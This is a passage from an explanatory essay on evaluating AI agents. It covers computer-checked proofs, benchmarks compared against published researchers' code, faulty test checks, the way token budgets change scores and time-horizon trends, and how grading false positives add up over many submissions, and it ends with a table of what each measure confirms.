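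The test can also understate progress. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If evaluators keep removing tasks that agents can do, agents will always look incapable of replacing anyone.

### Proofs and other results that don't need a judge

Success rates on computer-checked proofs are harder to inflate because they don't depend on a judge's leniency or the agent's confidence. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and earlier steps under fixed rules. It checks the whole argument instead of a few test cases.

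People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, because a checker will also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. An OpenAI model proved a result about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version. The written version is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI had not released it by 12 November.

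Fermat's Last Theorem is easier to check in this respect, since its statement fits on one line. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Claude Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of it in 30 hours. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so Fable 5.2's achievement was turning a very long argument into a form a computer can check. The Yang–Mills result is evidence of a different ability, finding new mathematics.

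These proofs show that the capability exists, but not how often an attempt succeeds. A system that finds a proof in only one attempt out of a thousand is almost certain to succeed at least once in 10,000 independent attempts, and the checker will discard the failures. Most ordinary work has no such checker, so if an agent books the wrong date in one attempt out of ten, the traveller has to notice the mistake. Despite its proof of Fermat's theorem, Fable 5.2 did not meet the employee standard on any of Epoch AI's tasks.

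Some benchmarks compare an agent's work with human results instead of relying on a judge's opinion. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one called FrontierCS 2, for which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, removed the main contribution from the code of 48 computer science papers. An agent has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that performs better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22. An agent might remember some of the published methods, but it still has to beat them. With only 48 tasks, the six-task difference is too small to show which model is better.

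### Scores that are too low

Faulty tests can hide progress by failing correct work, as OSWorld's outdated checks did. Estimates of this effect on SWE-bench Verified depend on which tasks are examined. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in more than half of the tasks it examined, but when METR's maintainers reviewed rejected repairs for 27 tasks, they found valid work on only one. OpenAI chose tasks where faults were likely, and a faulty test hides no progress when the agent's repair is wrong anyway.

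A low score can also mean that the agent ran out of computing budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. In the main experiment, six models each attempted every task five times under each of two conditions, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens. When an agent's record grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier part so that the agent could continue.

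AISI's summary of this work, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, all the models stopped improving within the usual budget. Extra compute seems to help most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code.

A fixed token budget limits agents most on long tasks, because tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI's simulated network attack *The Last Ones* takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An agent's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds four times out of five. On AISI's shorter security tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours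 to 14.

Newer models benefited more from extra tokens, so the growth in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. AISI had previously estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months with the smaller budget. If that estimate is the baseline, a 60% steeper trend would mean doubling about every three months. Benchmarks with tight token limits may therefore understate progress even when their graders make no mistakes.

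But larger budgets can increase the effect of grading errors. In one condition, McFadyen and colleagues told agents whether each submission was correct and allowed up to 999 submissions. As with repeated attempts, one false pass is enough for a task to count as solved. With a 2% false positive rate and independent errors, an agent that cannot do the task would have a 64% chance of passing within 50 submissions. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, so some of the improvement there could come from false passes. The security tasks are better evidence because an agent has to submit an exact hidden string.

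An agent's score with a small token budget can be correct even if the agent scores higher with a larger one. An agent that runs out of tokens has failed for a user who can't pay for more. But comparisons are misleading if a developer gives its new model a much larger budget than the old one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing each generation of models at the same wide range of budgets.

### What each measure confirms

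The measures support different parts of the claim that agents are improving.

| Measure | Direction | Size | Ranking | Usefulness at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Confirms a rise | A large rise, partly from better harnesses | Supports Fable 5.2's lead in Anthropic's tests | Professional quality on 41.3% of projects at best |
| METR's maintainer reviews | Confirms a rise up to late 2025 | Perhaps two-thirds of the yearly rise in test scores | Too few tasks to rank close models | About half of the repairs that pass are acceptable |
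| FrontierCode 2.0 | Too new for a long trend | Not comparable with version 1.1 | Mostly agrees with version 1.1 | Substantial room for improvement |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | One task now partly automated | Too few tasks | Separates two models that tie on the index | No remaining task meets the employee standard |
| Computer-checked proofs | Confirm new capabilities | No success rate | No comparison under equal conditions | Mathematics only |
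| AISI's larger budgets | Confirm a rise | Faster growth on security tasks | Can change with the budget | Depends on what the user can afford |

Kang's warning is sound for anyone who reads a benchmark score as the share of real work an agent can do, or who chooses between two models based on a small lead. But it is hard to conclude that benchmark gains should count for nothing, because people applied a different standard in the Remote Labor Index and the maintainers' reviews and still found large improvements. We can't use either to verify the exact gain on another benchmark, because they cover different tasks and the maintainers reviewed no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.
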